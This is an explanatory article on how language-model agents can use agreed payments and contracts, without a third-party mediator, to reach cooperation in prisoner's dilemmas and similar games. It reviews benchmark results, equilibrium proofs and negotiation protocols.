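# Contracts among language-model agents in social dilemmas, without a third-party mediator

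## The dilemma, the contract and the jobs a third party can do

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by not cooperating, yet all of them do worse when nobody cooperates. For example, each boat fishing a shared lake gains by catching more, but if every boat does so, the stock collapses. The same problem can arise between language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, reads a situation and chooses actions to pursue a user's goal. People have started using these agents to trade and bargain on their behalf, and two agents with different users will sometimes each be able to gain at the other's expense, although both would be better off if neither did.

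One way to resolve the dilemma is a contract, in which the agents agree in advance what each will do, or what each will pay the other depending on their actions. The agreement changes which choice is best for each agent. Human parties often bring in an outsider to help, perhaps to chair the talks or hold the money. Without a third-party mediator, the agents work out the agreement among themselves and then choose their own actions under it.

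### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players and two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the other player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
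| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these payoffs in a benchmark of ways to get language models to cooperate. Other numbers would work as long as a player gets the most for defecting alone, less when both cooperate, still less when both defect, and the least for cooperating alone. With these numbers, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and adds 2 to the other player's score.

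If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 3. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns one point more in either case, so a player who cares only about its own points does not need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. Formally, action *a* strictly dominates action *a′* for player *i* if *uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)* for every combination *a₋ᵢ* of the other players' actions, where *uᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff. Action *a* weakly dominates *a′* if it never does worse and does better in at least one case.

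When both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they would both cooperate and get 2 each if they could decide jointly. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. A player who switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting.

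The problem also arises with more than two players. In the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues also used, three players each hold one unit and may put it into a common pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. Each contributed unit returns only half a unit to the player who gave it, so holding back is the dominant strategy, even though all three players finish with 1.5 units if everyone contributes and only 1 if nobody does.

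### Why promises are not enough

Defection stays dominant even if the players can talk before they choose. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) defines such cheap talk as costless, non-binding communication. It can change what a player expects the other to do, but it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If both players promise to cooperate and each believes the other, each thinks it is in the left-hand column, where defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If a player doubts the promise, it thinks it may be in the right-hand column, where defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0.

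Tewolde and colleagues list three devices that cannot resolve a social dilemma: cheap talk, a commitment by a single player, and a third party who recommends an action to each player but leaves the choice with them. If one player commits to cooperating and the other sees this, the other gets 3 by defecting. A third party's recommendation fails because it binds the players no more than a promise does.

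Language models break promises when they gain by it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games, each played once in groups of three to five. Each model learned what every player, itself included, had publicly announced, and then chose its action privately. On average, the models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. In games with only two actions, when a model could gain by deviating, it did so more than 70% of the time. The researchers assigned the announcements, so no model broke a promise it had written itself. Shi and colleagues expect that models would break their own promises too, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The six games included the public goods game but not the prisoner's dilemma.

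Lorè and colleagues had four small open models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, with or without a one-sentence message from each side before every round. Messages raised the rate of the cooperative action by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game, and also raised payoffs. These results are not a clear counterexample to the theory, because players in a repeated game can respond to a defection in the next round, which gives promises some backing that they lack in a single play. The models also behaved very differently from the calculating players the theory assumes. Without messages, one of them (Qwen 2.5 7B) switched action every round in 91.5% of its runs, whatever the incentives, so much of the messages' effect was to steady erratic play.

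Unlike talk, a contract changes the payoff table. Tewolde and colleagues define a contract narrowly, as a zero-sum change to the payoffs, in which a side payment moves points from one player to another without changing the total. Schiavone's *Use Your Words* defines it more broadly, as a set of terms that govern the agents' actions and may carry a penalty or a transfer of reward. Both definitions fit an agreement that all parties accept and that fixes actions or payments depending on what each party does. To be more than cheap talk, the agreement must also be binding, meaning that its consequences follow automatically and no party can gain by ignoring it.

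### What language models do when left alone

Whether any of this is needed depends on how the models play without help. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning before it answers. Each model played against every model, including itself, in four social dilemmas played once. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and called the actions A0 and A1 so that it could not rely on familiar names.

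The average normalised payoff was 0.072, on a scale where 0 is what the players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. The two models that answered without a reasoning stage defected like the rest, so reasoning made no visible difference. Only GPT-4o (May 2024 version) still cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

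In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the average was 1.097 points. If five models always defected and GPT-4o cooperated half the time, the expected average over all pairings would be 1.083, so nearly all of the apparent cooperation came from GPT-4o, an old model. It earned 0.722 points, less than the 1 point that constant defection guarantees. The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earn more take a growing share. The normalised average fell to 0.021 as the more cooperative models died out.

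Those six models date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer the strongest available. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer baseline from nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. When the prisoner's dilemma was played once, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The study sampled only ten decisions per model, and several of the models are small or cheap versions. Two of the researchers also worked on CoopEval, so the study is closer to a repetition by an overlapping team than an independent check. Still, its result agrees with the earlier one and gives no sign that newer models have moved back towards cooperation.

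Both teams measured what a model does in a single encounter when its goal is its own score. An instruction to be fair or public-spirited could well change the results, and other researchers have tried this. Tewolde and colleagues object that this approach relies on every user, or every company that supplies a model, choosing to give such an instruction, and a user whose agent faces kind opponents gains by leaving it out.

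In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play twenty rounds against scripted partners. The models' cooperation depended mainly on how the partner played and on the partner's initial reputation. Some models kept cooperating to the end, while others systematically defected in the last round, when no later rounds remained. As a control, the experiment included a "harmony" game, whose payoffs make cooperation the dominant action. The three models cooperated almost uniformly in this game, whereas earlier models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) had done so less reliably. Defection in the newer models therefore looks like a response to the payoffs rather than a fixed habit, so a contract that changes the payoffs could reduce it.

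One serious objection to the dominance argument is especially strong for language models. The argument holds the other player's choice fixed while a player compares its own options, but two agents that run on the same model may not choose independently. Kundu and colleagues model this with *b*, the probability that the other player would make the same switch as oneself. A player who moves from mutual cooperation to defection then gets 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise. The expected payoff is 3 − 2*b*, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when *b* exceeds one half. Whether a rational agent should reason this way is an old dispute. Evidential decision theory allows an agent to treat its own choice as evidence about the other's, while causal decision theory does not, because the choice has no effect on what the other does.

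The models also split on it. Six of the nine cooperated fully when told that they were 100% similar to their opponent, while GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls, which makes similarity an unreliable basis for cooperation. A binding contract that makes cooperation dominant avoids the dispute, because an agent then does best by cooperating even if it treats the other's choice as independent of its own.

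### Four jobs that "third party" can mean

Agents that "contract without a third party" may lack quite different kinds of help. Suppose two people own the two flats in a house and share its roof. An owner who pays for repairs gets back less than they spend, because half the benefit goes to the other owner, but both are better off if both pay than if neither does. They decide to make an agreement, and four outsiders offer their services.

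A neighbour acts as a moderator. She chairs the conversation, proposes a compromise when it stalls and helps with the wording, but pays nothing towards the roof. A managing agent offers to take over the decision itself. Either owner may authorise the agent to pay that owner's share, and both have read the agent's rule, which is to pay both shares if both owners have signed and nothing if only one has. In game theory, a mediator is a third party like this agent, to which players may hand their choice of action. Everyday English would call the neighbour a mediator, which causes a fair amount of confusion. A notary writes down the terms, keeps the copy and, a year later, tells the owners whether a broken gutter counts as part of "the roof". A bank acts as the enforcer by holding a deposit from each owner and giving it to the other if the depositor fails to pay.

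An owner could hire any of the four without the rest. The neighbour has no power to make anyone pay, and the bank doesn't need to know how the talks went. The notary and the bank depend on each other, however, because the bank cannot release a deposit until someone has established that a payment was due and did not arrive.

Contracting without a third-party mediator removes the neighbour and the managing agent. The owners negotiate directly, and each makes or withholds their own payment. Schiavone has this setting in mind when objecting to an earlier system for agents in the game Minecraft, which needed a third party to help moderate the negotiation. Schiavone argues that parties of equal standing often have to deal with each other in isolation, and that a more powerful outsider is not always available.

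Someone or something still has to do the notary's and the bank's work. The owners might both sign one document and set up automatic payments. For software agents, the record can be a shared text or a piece of code, and where the wording is ambiguous, a judge model (a language model that decides what an agreement means or whether a move falls under it) can do the notary's job. Schiavone's system has no moderator, but an assisting language model summarises the negotiation into a final contract before play begins. This model records the agreement, but it comes close to drafting when the proposals conflict and it has to choose one. The system has no enforcement, and Schiavone acknowledges that nothing verifies whether the agents keep to the contract and suggests adding a "judiciary" model later.

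In the contract condition of CoopEval, the models propose terms and vote on them, and no outsider chooses their actions. The benchmark's software counts the votes, keeps the winning text and applies the agreed payments to the scores. Because the software reliably does the last two jobs, the players can be sure that payments will be made and only have to work out how large they need to be.

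## How agreed payments make cooperation the best choice

A contract, in Tewolde and colleagues' narrow sense, adds a transfer to every outcome of a game. For each combination of actions *a*, player *i* receives an amount *tᵢ(a)*, or pays if the amount is negative, and the player's payoff becomes *vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + tᵢ(a)*. The contract removes no actions, so a player who has signed it can still defect. Because the transfers sum to zero across the players, the group gains only if the transfers lead players to act differently.

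### A payment for cooperating

Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that whoever cooperates collects *M* points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and if both defect, neither owes anything. Points therefore change hands only when one player cooperates and the other defects. With *M* = 1.5, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
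| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

With the agreed payments, cooperation is strictly dominant. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1.5. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 1.5 and defecting earns 1.

The same comparison shows how large the payment must be. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 3 − *M*. Against a defector, cooperating yields *M* and defecting yields 1. In both cases, cooperating is better when *M* is greater than 1, and the player is indifferent when *M* is exactly 1. This threshold equals the one point a player gives up by cooperating in the original game.

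*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) opens with the same contract, worded as a fine of 1.5 that a defector pays to the other player. Its payoffs are 3 points lower in every cell, which doesn't change the comparison.

When both players cooperate, neither makes a net payment, so a larger *M* doesn't affect their payoffs. It does affect who loses when one player defects by accident. If *M* is at least 2, the cooperator still gets at least 2, while the defector gets 1 or less. In CoopEval, most of the contracts that language models proposed for this game made cooperation at least weakly dominant, so a payment of the right size is not hard to find here.

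### How large the payment has to be

The rule extends to larger groups if each player who cooperates collects *M* from each of the others. The amount a player pays then depends only on how many of the others cooperate, which it cannot control. It collects (*n* − 1)*M* if it cooperates and nothing otherwise, where *n* is the number of players. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominant exactly when (*n* − 1)*M* is greater than the most a player could ever gain by not cooperating.

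In the three-player public goods game, each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player. Suppose that *m* of the other two players contribute. The remaining player then gets:

- 0.5(*m* + 1) + 2*M* − *mM* if it contributes
- 1 + 0.5*m* − *mM* if it keeps its unit

Contributing earns 2*M* − 0.5 more than not contributing, however many of the others contribute, so it is strictly dominant when *M* exceeds 0.25. With *M* = 0.3, for example, contributing earns 1.1 rather than 1 if neither of the others contributes, 1.3 rather than 1.2 if one does, and 1.5 rather than 1.4 if both do.

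In the traveler's dilemma, the size of the payment also affects how much reasoning the players need. Two sellers each set a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Without a contract, each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, and eliminating dominated prices step by step leaves both at 2. Suppose that, under a contract, a seller who sets 5 collects *M* from the other. The table gives one seller's payoff for each pair of prices.

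| Own price | Other sets 2 | Other sets 3 | Other sets 4 | Other sets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 − *M* |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 − *M* |
| **4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 − *M* |
| **5** | *M* | 1 + *M* | 2 + *M* | 5 |

If the other seller sets 5, the best alternative to 5 is 4, which pays 6 − *M*. Both sellers setting 5 is therefore an equilibrium when *M* exceeds 1. For 5 to be dominant, it must also be the best reply to every lower price. If the other seller sets 4, a price of 3 pays 5 and a price of 5 pays 2 + *M*, so *M* must exceed 3. If the other sets 3, a price of 2 pays 4 and a price of 5 pays 1 + *M*, so *M* must again exceed 3. If the other sets 2, *M* only has to exceed 2. So 5 is strictly dominant when *M* exceeds 3.

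A payment between 1 and 3 is less reliable than one above 3. With *M* = 1.5, it is still an equilibrium for both sellers to set 2, because a seller who switches to 5 alone gets 1.5 instead of 2. Once *M* exceeds 2, that equilibrium disappears, and eliminating dominated prices one after another leaves only 5. But a seller has to work out which prices the other will rule out, and a weak reasoner could fail at that. When *M* is above 3, a seller doesn't have to consider what the other will do.

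In the trust game, the fourth dilemma in CoopEval, one player decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. If both cooperate, they get 10 points each, but a partner who keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with 0. The partner gains 10 by not sharing, so the payment *M* has to exceed 10, which is as much as the partner earns by cooperating. The investor has no reason to defect on a partner who shares, so a contract under which only the partner pays would be enough.

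### From a suitable contract to an agreement

A contract with the right *M* takes effect only once the players adopt it. In CoopEval, each player proposes a contract, and the players then vote, approving as many proposals as they like. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random, and each player then accepts or rejects it. They play with the changed payoffs if everyone accepts, and play the original game otherwise.

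Tewolde and colleagues prove that this procedure can lead players who care only about their own payoffs to cooperate. Let *s\** be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and *a* a combination of actions that gives every player more than *s\** does. In the prisoner's dilemma, *s\** is mutual defection and *a* is mutual cooperation. By their Theorem 1, the players can get the payoffs of *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of plans that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. Such an equilibrium cannot rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

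The proof uses a contract *χ* under which each player who plays its part of *a* collects *M* from each of the others, where *M* is larger than anything a player could gain by changing its own action. Every player plans to propose *χ*, to approve only *χ*, to accept it if it wins and then to play its part of *a*. In all other cases, it plans to reject the contract and play its part of *s\**. Working backwards from the last stage shows that no player gains by departing from this plan:

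1. **Actions.** Suppose *χ* is in force and *k* of the others play their part. Player *i* pays *kM* whatever it does, and collects (*n* − 1)*M* only if it plays its own part. Since *M* exceeds any possible gain from another action, playing its part is strictly dominant. When everybody does so, the payments cancel and each player gets *uᵢ(a)*.
2. **Acceptance.** If the others accept *χ*, player *i* gets *uᵢ(a)* by accepting and only *uᵢ(s\*)* by rejecting, so it accepts.
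3. **Voting.** The others will reject any contract except *χ*. Helping a different proposal to win can therefore lead only to *s\**, so a player does best to approve *χ* alone.
4. **Proposals.** Proposing something else doesn't help either. With two players, one of them could force a tie by proposing and voting for its own contract, but if that contract won the draw, the other player would reject it and both would be back at *s\**.

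The published proof has one gap. It has the players play *s\** whenever *χ* is not in force, even after they have all accepted some other contract, but *s\** may not be an equilibrium under that contract's payments. Letting them play any equilibrium of the game they have actually reached fixes this. Everyone plans to reject other contracts, so no player can put one into force alone, and the rest of the proof still holds.

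Theorem 1 shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but it does not rule out equilibria in which players defect. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma plans to reject every contract and then defect. A contract needs everyone's acceptance, so a player who switches to accepting changes nothing while the other still rejects. After the rejection, the original payoffs apply and defection is dominant. Neither player gains by changing its own plan, so these plans also form an equilibrium. Subgame perfection doesn't rule it out, because the same plans can include cooperating if *χ* were in force.

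However, this bad equilibrium is fragile. When *χ* is up for acceptance, accepting it is weakly dominant, because accepting makes no difference if the other player rejects and raises the payoff from 1 to 2 if the other player accepts. So a player who thinks there is even a small chance that the other will accept should accept too.

### Why one-sided promises can fail

Because the payments make cooperation the best choice, it may seem enough for each player to promise to pay the other for cooperating, without a joint contract. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing, people will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, restate the reasoning for two people. If your action is worth *x* to me and costs you only *y*, I can pay you an amount between *y* and *x*, and we both gain.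 In the prisoner's dilemma, *x* is 2 and *y* is 1.

Jackson and Wilkie (2005) asked whether players would choose to make the right promises. In their model, all players simultaneously announce binding promises of payments that depend on the actions in the game, and then they play. Players can make promises without anyone's consent, and the model has no bargaining costs, hidden information or broken promises.

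In one example, two people can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them, and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. If nobody contributes, both get 0. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If each person promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing would become weakly dominant and both could end up with 2.

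The first person has a more profitable promise, though. Given the second person's promise of 2, the first can offer to pay slightly more than 1, say 1 + *ε*, for every contribution, including the first person's own. The net payoffs become:

| | Second contributes | Second does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First contributes** | 2 − 2*ε*, 2 + 2*ε* | −*ε*, 3 + *ε* |
| **First does not** | 3 − *ε*, *ε* | 0, 0 |

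The first person now does better by not contributing, whatever the second person does. The second person can foresee this and still contributes, because contributing yields *ε* and not contributing yields nothing. The first person's promise to make a payment if they themselves contribute makes their refusal to contribute credible, so they end up with almost 3 instead of 2. The pair of promises that would have led both to contribute is therefore not an equilibrium.

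Jackson and Wilkie define a player's "solo payoff" as the amount it could secure if it alone could make promises. They prove that, in a two-player game, non-random promises can support an outcome only if each player gets at least its solo payoff. In the public goods example, the solo payoff is 3, because a player can refuse to contribute and pay the other just over 1 to contribute. The two solo payoffs add up to 6, but the best outcome totals only 4, so non-random promises cannot support any outcome. In the only remaining equilibria, the players choose their promises at random, and those equilibria are inefficient.

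Tewolde and colleagues cite this work as showing that one-sided promises will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That is true of Jackson and Wilkie's payoffs, but not of every prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs in CoopEval, a player who defects and pays the other just over 1 to cooperate ends up with just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. If each player promises to pay 1 whenever it defects on a cooperator, both can cooperate in equilibrium, and no other promise earns either of them more. But both are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and any smaller payment would make defecting the better choice. A jointly accepted contract can remove this indifference by setting *M* at 1.5.

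One-sided promises can also eliminate a good equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, describe a version of chicken in which the total payoff is highest when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, for payoffs of 1 and 2. If the first driver promises to pay the second 20 in exactly that case, going straight becomes the first driver's dominant action. The second driver then does best to swerve, and the payoffs are 2 and 0. The first driver gains a point without having to pay the 20, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

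### Giving the other side a say

In these examples, one player changes the game to its own advantage and the other cannot object. Allowing objections prevents much of the resulting harm. In *Efficient equilibrium side contracts*, Yamada (2003) adds binding rules for accepting or rejecting side payments. Under these rules, any actions that maximise the total payoff can occur in equilibrium, provided that the bilateral contracts depend on one another. In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, Yamada (2005) finds that two players who take turns making promises also do better, in one respect, than players who announce them simultaneously.

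Geffner and colleagues consider a simple veto, in which each player votes after the promises are made and a single objection cancels every promise and returns everyone to the original game. Under this rule, the players can reach any division of the largest possible total that leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. Geffner and colleagues call this veto unrealistic because it lets players cancel commitments that others have already made binding. This criticism has little force against the contracts in CoopEval, which take effect only after everyone has accepted them.

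Their own proposal needs no veto. It has the players build up their commitments in small steps:

1. Each player commits to payments for the possible outcomes, up to a small cap *δ* per outcome. It can promise the payment to another player or promise to destroy the payoff.
2. Everyone sees the new commitments, and the payoffs change accordingly.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to the first step.
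4. If anyone refuses, the commitment phase ends, and they play the game with all the commitments made so far.

Suppose two players each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A and −2 each if their choices differ. If both choose B, the first player gets 10 and the second gets −3. Without payments, the only equilibrium is for both to choose A. Now suppose the first player can commit to pay the second if both choose B, adding at most 1 point to the commitment per round. After six rounds of adding 1 point, B gives them 4 and 3, and both choose it. If either departs from this schedule, they stop adding commitments and both choose A. The first player might prefer to stop after one round, when B would give it 9 and the second player −2, but both would then choose A and it would get 0.

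The cap keeps this threat credible because a player who departs from the schedule can change each payoff by at most 1 before the others end the phase, which is too little to stop mutual A from being an equilibrium. If promises were unlimited, one player could change which outcomes are equilibria in a single move, as the driver in the chicken example does.

Geffner and colleagues' main theorem applies when the starting equilibrium is "non-degenerate". Roughly, this means that small changes in the payoffs leave a similar equilibrium in place, and that every unused action is strictly worse. For some cap, the players can then reach any division of the maximum total that gives each of them strictly more than the starting equilibrium. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition. It gives each player 1, and the maximum total is 4, so the players can reach a split of 2 and 2 or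 one of 2.9 and 1.1.

The condition matters because an equilibrium gives no protection if a tiny payment can break it. Geffner and colleagues construct a game in which both players get 5 at the starting equilibrium and could get 6 each by cooperating. With an arbitrarily small payment, the first player can break that equilibrium and force an outcome that gives it at least 9 and leaves the other with about 2. No gradual schedule can prevent this, because the first player gains so much from its first step.

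Players may not find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists, because each would prefer a different split of the gain and someone has to choose one. One suggested default is to divide the gain equally when the players have no explicit agreement.

### Contracts in games that last

The games so far end after one choice. Christoffersen and colleagues study contracts in games where the situation changes over many steps. In one, Cleanup, agents earn points by eating apples, but the apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns nothing, so each agent prefers to leave it to the others. Under a contract, the agents who eat the apples can pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes.

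Their contracts specify a zero-sum transfer for each combination of situation and actions, and may add a transfer on signing. One designated agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract applies for the rest of the game. A longer version by Haupt, Christoffersen, Damani and Hadfield-Menell appeared in a journal in 2024.

The main theorem states that every subgame perfect equilibrium of this arrangement maximises the agents' total reward. This is stronger than Theorem 1 of CoopEval, which shows only that a good equilibrium exists. The main theorem requires that the agents observe everything relevant and that the proposer can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts. In general, that set must include transfers as large as the most an agent could earn over the whole game. A contract must also identify who departed from the plan, which may require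 a record of every agent's actions. If the next situation already shows who did, a much simpler contract is enough.

The proposer can never expect more than the maximum total payoff minus what the others would get without a contract, because otherwise somebody would refuse. It can reach this limit with a contract that penalises every departure from the best joint plan and uses the signing payment to collect the surplus. The others are then indifferent between accepting and refusing, but they cannot refuse in equilibrium, because the proposer could win them over by offering slightly more.

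That last step assumes agents accept any offer that makes them strictly better off. But in the formal model all agents have to accept at the same moment, so an agent who expects another to refuse loses nothing by also refusing. This is the same deadlock as universal rejection in CoopEval. The stronger result therefore depends on agents voting as if their own vote decided the outcome.

Even when a contract produces cooperation, the proposer takes the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could offer the contract with *M* = 1.5 and charge 1 point for signing. Both players would cooperate, but the proposer would get 3 points and the other only 1, the same as under mutual defection. Christoffersen and colleagues accept that such outcomes can be unfair and suggest limiting the transfers, though this may reduce the total reward. They find that letting several agents propose contracts, another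 possible remedy, can lead to inefficient equilibria, because an agent can use its own proposal to improve what it would get by refusing someone else's.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to use such contracts by training groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. The agents were not language models and learned by trial and error from their rewards. Each contract's form was designed by hand, so the agents chose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. For comparison, the researchers also trained selfish agents without contracts, selfish agents that could give each other rewards as gifts, and a single controller that chose all the actions to maximise the total reward.

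In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts brought groups of all three sizes tested to the best joint outcome, while selfish agents did much worse, with or without gifts. Gifts don't solve the problem because an agent can withhold its gift once the other has cooperated. In harder games, such as Cleanup with four or eight agents, ordinary training with contracts also fell short. The agents had to learn how to behave under a contract while learning which contract to propose, so their early estimates of a contract's value were poor.

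The researchers therefore trained the agents in two stages, first to play under randomly chosen contracts and then to propose and accept contracts. In the three more complex games, this method almost always did at least as well as the single controller. The exception was a two-agent version of a harvesting game, where the agents had so much space that they hardly competed. The results, from five runs per setting, show that selfish learners can find good terms within a form of contract that somebody else has designed, but not that they can design the form themselves.

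### When payoffs cannot change hands

The derivations so far assume that when one player transfers a point to another, the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses. Points in a benchmark meet this condition exactly, and money between two companies may come close. The condition can fail when agents act for people who value different things. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of an item that is worth less to anyone who receives it than to its emotionally attached owner. Jackson and Wilkie also assume transferable payoffs and leave other cases open.

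If part of each payment is lost in transfer, a contract needs larger payments to make cooperation dominant. Suppose the receiver in the prisoner's dilemma gains only a fraction *λ* of each point that the other player pays, and that payments still cancel when both cooperate. Defecting against a cooperator still costs the full *M*, so *M* must exceed 1, as before. But a player who cooperates against a defector receives only *λM*, so *M* must also exceed 1/*λ*. If half of every payment is lost, *M* must be greater than 2. If the whole payment is lost, no contract of this kind makes cooperation dominant, although any *M* above 1 still makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

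In that case, the players can use penalties instead. If each pledges to destroy more than 1 point of its own payoff whenever it defects, cooperation is strictly dominant again, without any transfers. This pledge fits the broader definition of a contract, which includes penalties, though it isn't zero-sum. Geffner and colleagues prove that players who gradually commit to destroying payoff can reach, without transfers, any outcome that makes all of them strictly better off than the starting equilibrium.

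Penalties alone don't help when cooperation would leave one party worse off. In another of Christoffersen and colleagues' games, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, and each car loses 1. Their combined score is highest if the cars hold back, but the cars would lose points and so would not sign a contract that only penalised them for driving on. The ambulance has to pay them, even when everyone keeps to the agreement.

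## Negotiating terms without a moderator

An early experiment with contracts between language-model agents took place in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for resources. In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) adapted Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the game. They removed the components that set Voyager's tasks and stored its skills, and added one for negotiating contracts and one for judging them.

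Yocum and colleagues published a negotiation between two agents, Gizmo and Glitch, in Double-Vein, one of their two games. In this game, two players mine iron and diamonds, which are worth different amounts to each of them. Gizmo offered to take all the iron, leave the diamonds to Glitch and pay Glitch 10 emeralds at the end. The iron was worth 48 emeralds to Gizmo and the diamonds 30 to Glitch, so a payment of 9 would have left them with 39 each. Glitch asked for 14, Gizmo countered with 9, and they settled on 11 after Glitch argued that diamonds took more effort to mine.

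Glitch asked for 14 emeralds because it made an arithmetic mistake. It compared the 40 emeralds it would have after a payment of 10 with the 48 that Gizmo would have before making that payment. Gizmo objected after working out that a payment of 14 would leave it with 34 and Glitch with 44. In this case, self-interest led Gizmo to catch an error that a moderator might have caught.

In the transcript, the two agents exchange offers and settle without anyone else speaking, although Schiavone describes this system as needing a third party to help moderate the negotiation. The third party that Yocum and colleagues describe is a judge, whose feedback the agents use to revise their behaviour. The judge's role is closer to a notary's than a moderator's.

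Yocum and colleagues call their experiments preliminary and describe the results in words. In Double-Vein, both contracts they present led to the best joint result, because each ore went to the player who valued it more. Without a contract, each player mined for itself and the joint result was lower. The other game was a version of Cleanup, in which mushrooms regrow only while the river has little slime. A contract that gave each player a permanent job worked best, followed by one that made the players swap jobs regularly, and then by no contract.

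### Taking turns to propose

Schiavone's protocol has no judge and no chair. It works as follows:

1. Each agent receives a description of the game and a contract template.
2. The agents speak in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent reads everything proposed so far and either proposes a contract or accepts the latest one.
3. The talks end when all the agents agree or the turns run out.
4. A separate language model, the summariser, writes the final contract in the form of the template.
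5. Every agent receives this contract with the game description, and play begins. In each round, the agents choose their actions separately.

Schiavone assumes that an agent accepts a contract only if it benefits, but nothing in the protocol checks this.

Agents can also have equal speaking turns but unequal bargaining power. When two agents negotiate, the last speaker can only accept the latest proposal or let the talks fail, because nobody has a turn left to accept a new one. If the last speaker cares only about its own payoff, it should accept anything better than no contract, so the agent that speaks before it can ask for nearly the whole gain from the contract. This matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, where an equal deal is the obvious one, but it could have mattered for Gizmo and Glitch.

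The summariser is a third party, though a limited one. In Schiavone's published algorithm, the summariser writes a final contract even if the agents have not agreed, and the agents never vote on its text. After failed talks, it would have to choose or combine terms that nobody had accepted. Even after successful talks, it could leave out a condition that one agent considered essential.

Most of this power would disappear if failed talks produced no contract and every agent had to confirm the summary before play. The problem doesn't arise in CoopEval, where the players accept or reject the contract's own text. It had little chance to arise in Schiavone's experiments either, since the agents always reached an agreement.

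### The five parts of the contract

Schiavone based the template on international agreements, including a 1997 cooperation agreement between the United Nations and Interpol. The table describes the template's five parts and gives an invented clause for each that two agents could use in ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Part | Content | Example clause |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation terms | The parties, the available actions and the meaning of each term | "Cooperate" means action 1 and "defect" means action 0. |
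| Contracted actions | Which agent takes which action on which turn | Both players choose action 1 in rounds 1 to 10. |
| Conditional sharing | Transfers of reward that sum to zero | A player who defects on a cooperator pays the cooperator 1.5 points. |
| Disallowed actions | Actions that break the contract | A player who chooses action 0 is in breach. |
| Commitment | A written pledge to follow the terms | Both players promise to keep to this contract. |

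The synchronisation terms give all the agents the same understanding at the start, like the definitions in a legal contract. The contracted actions can set up a rota in which the agents take turns benefiting at each other's expense. Over enough rounds, the gains even out and no agent has to pay another. With conditional sharing, each agent can keep the same role throughout, because those who gain from the arrangement compensate those who lose.

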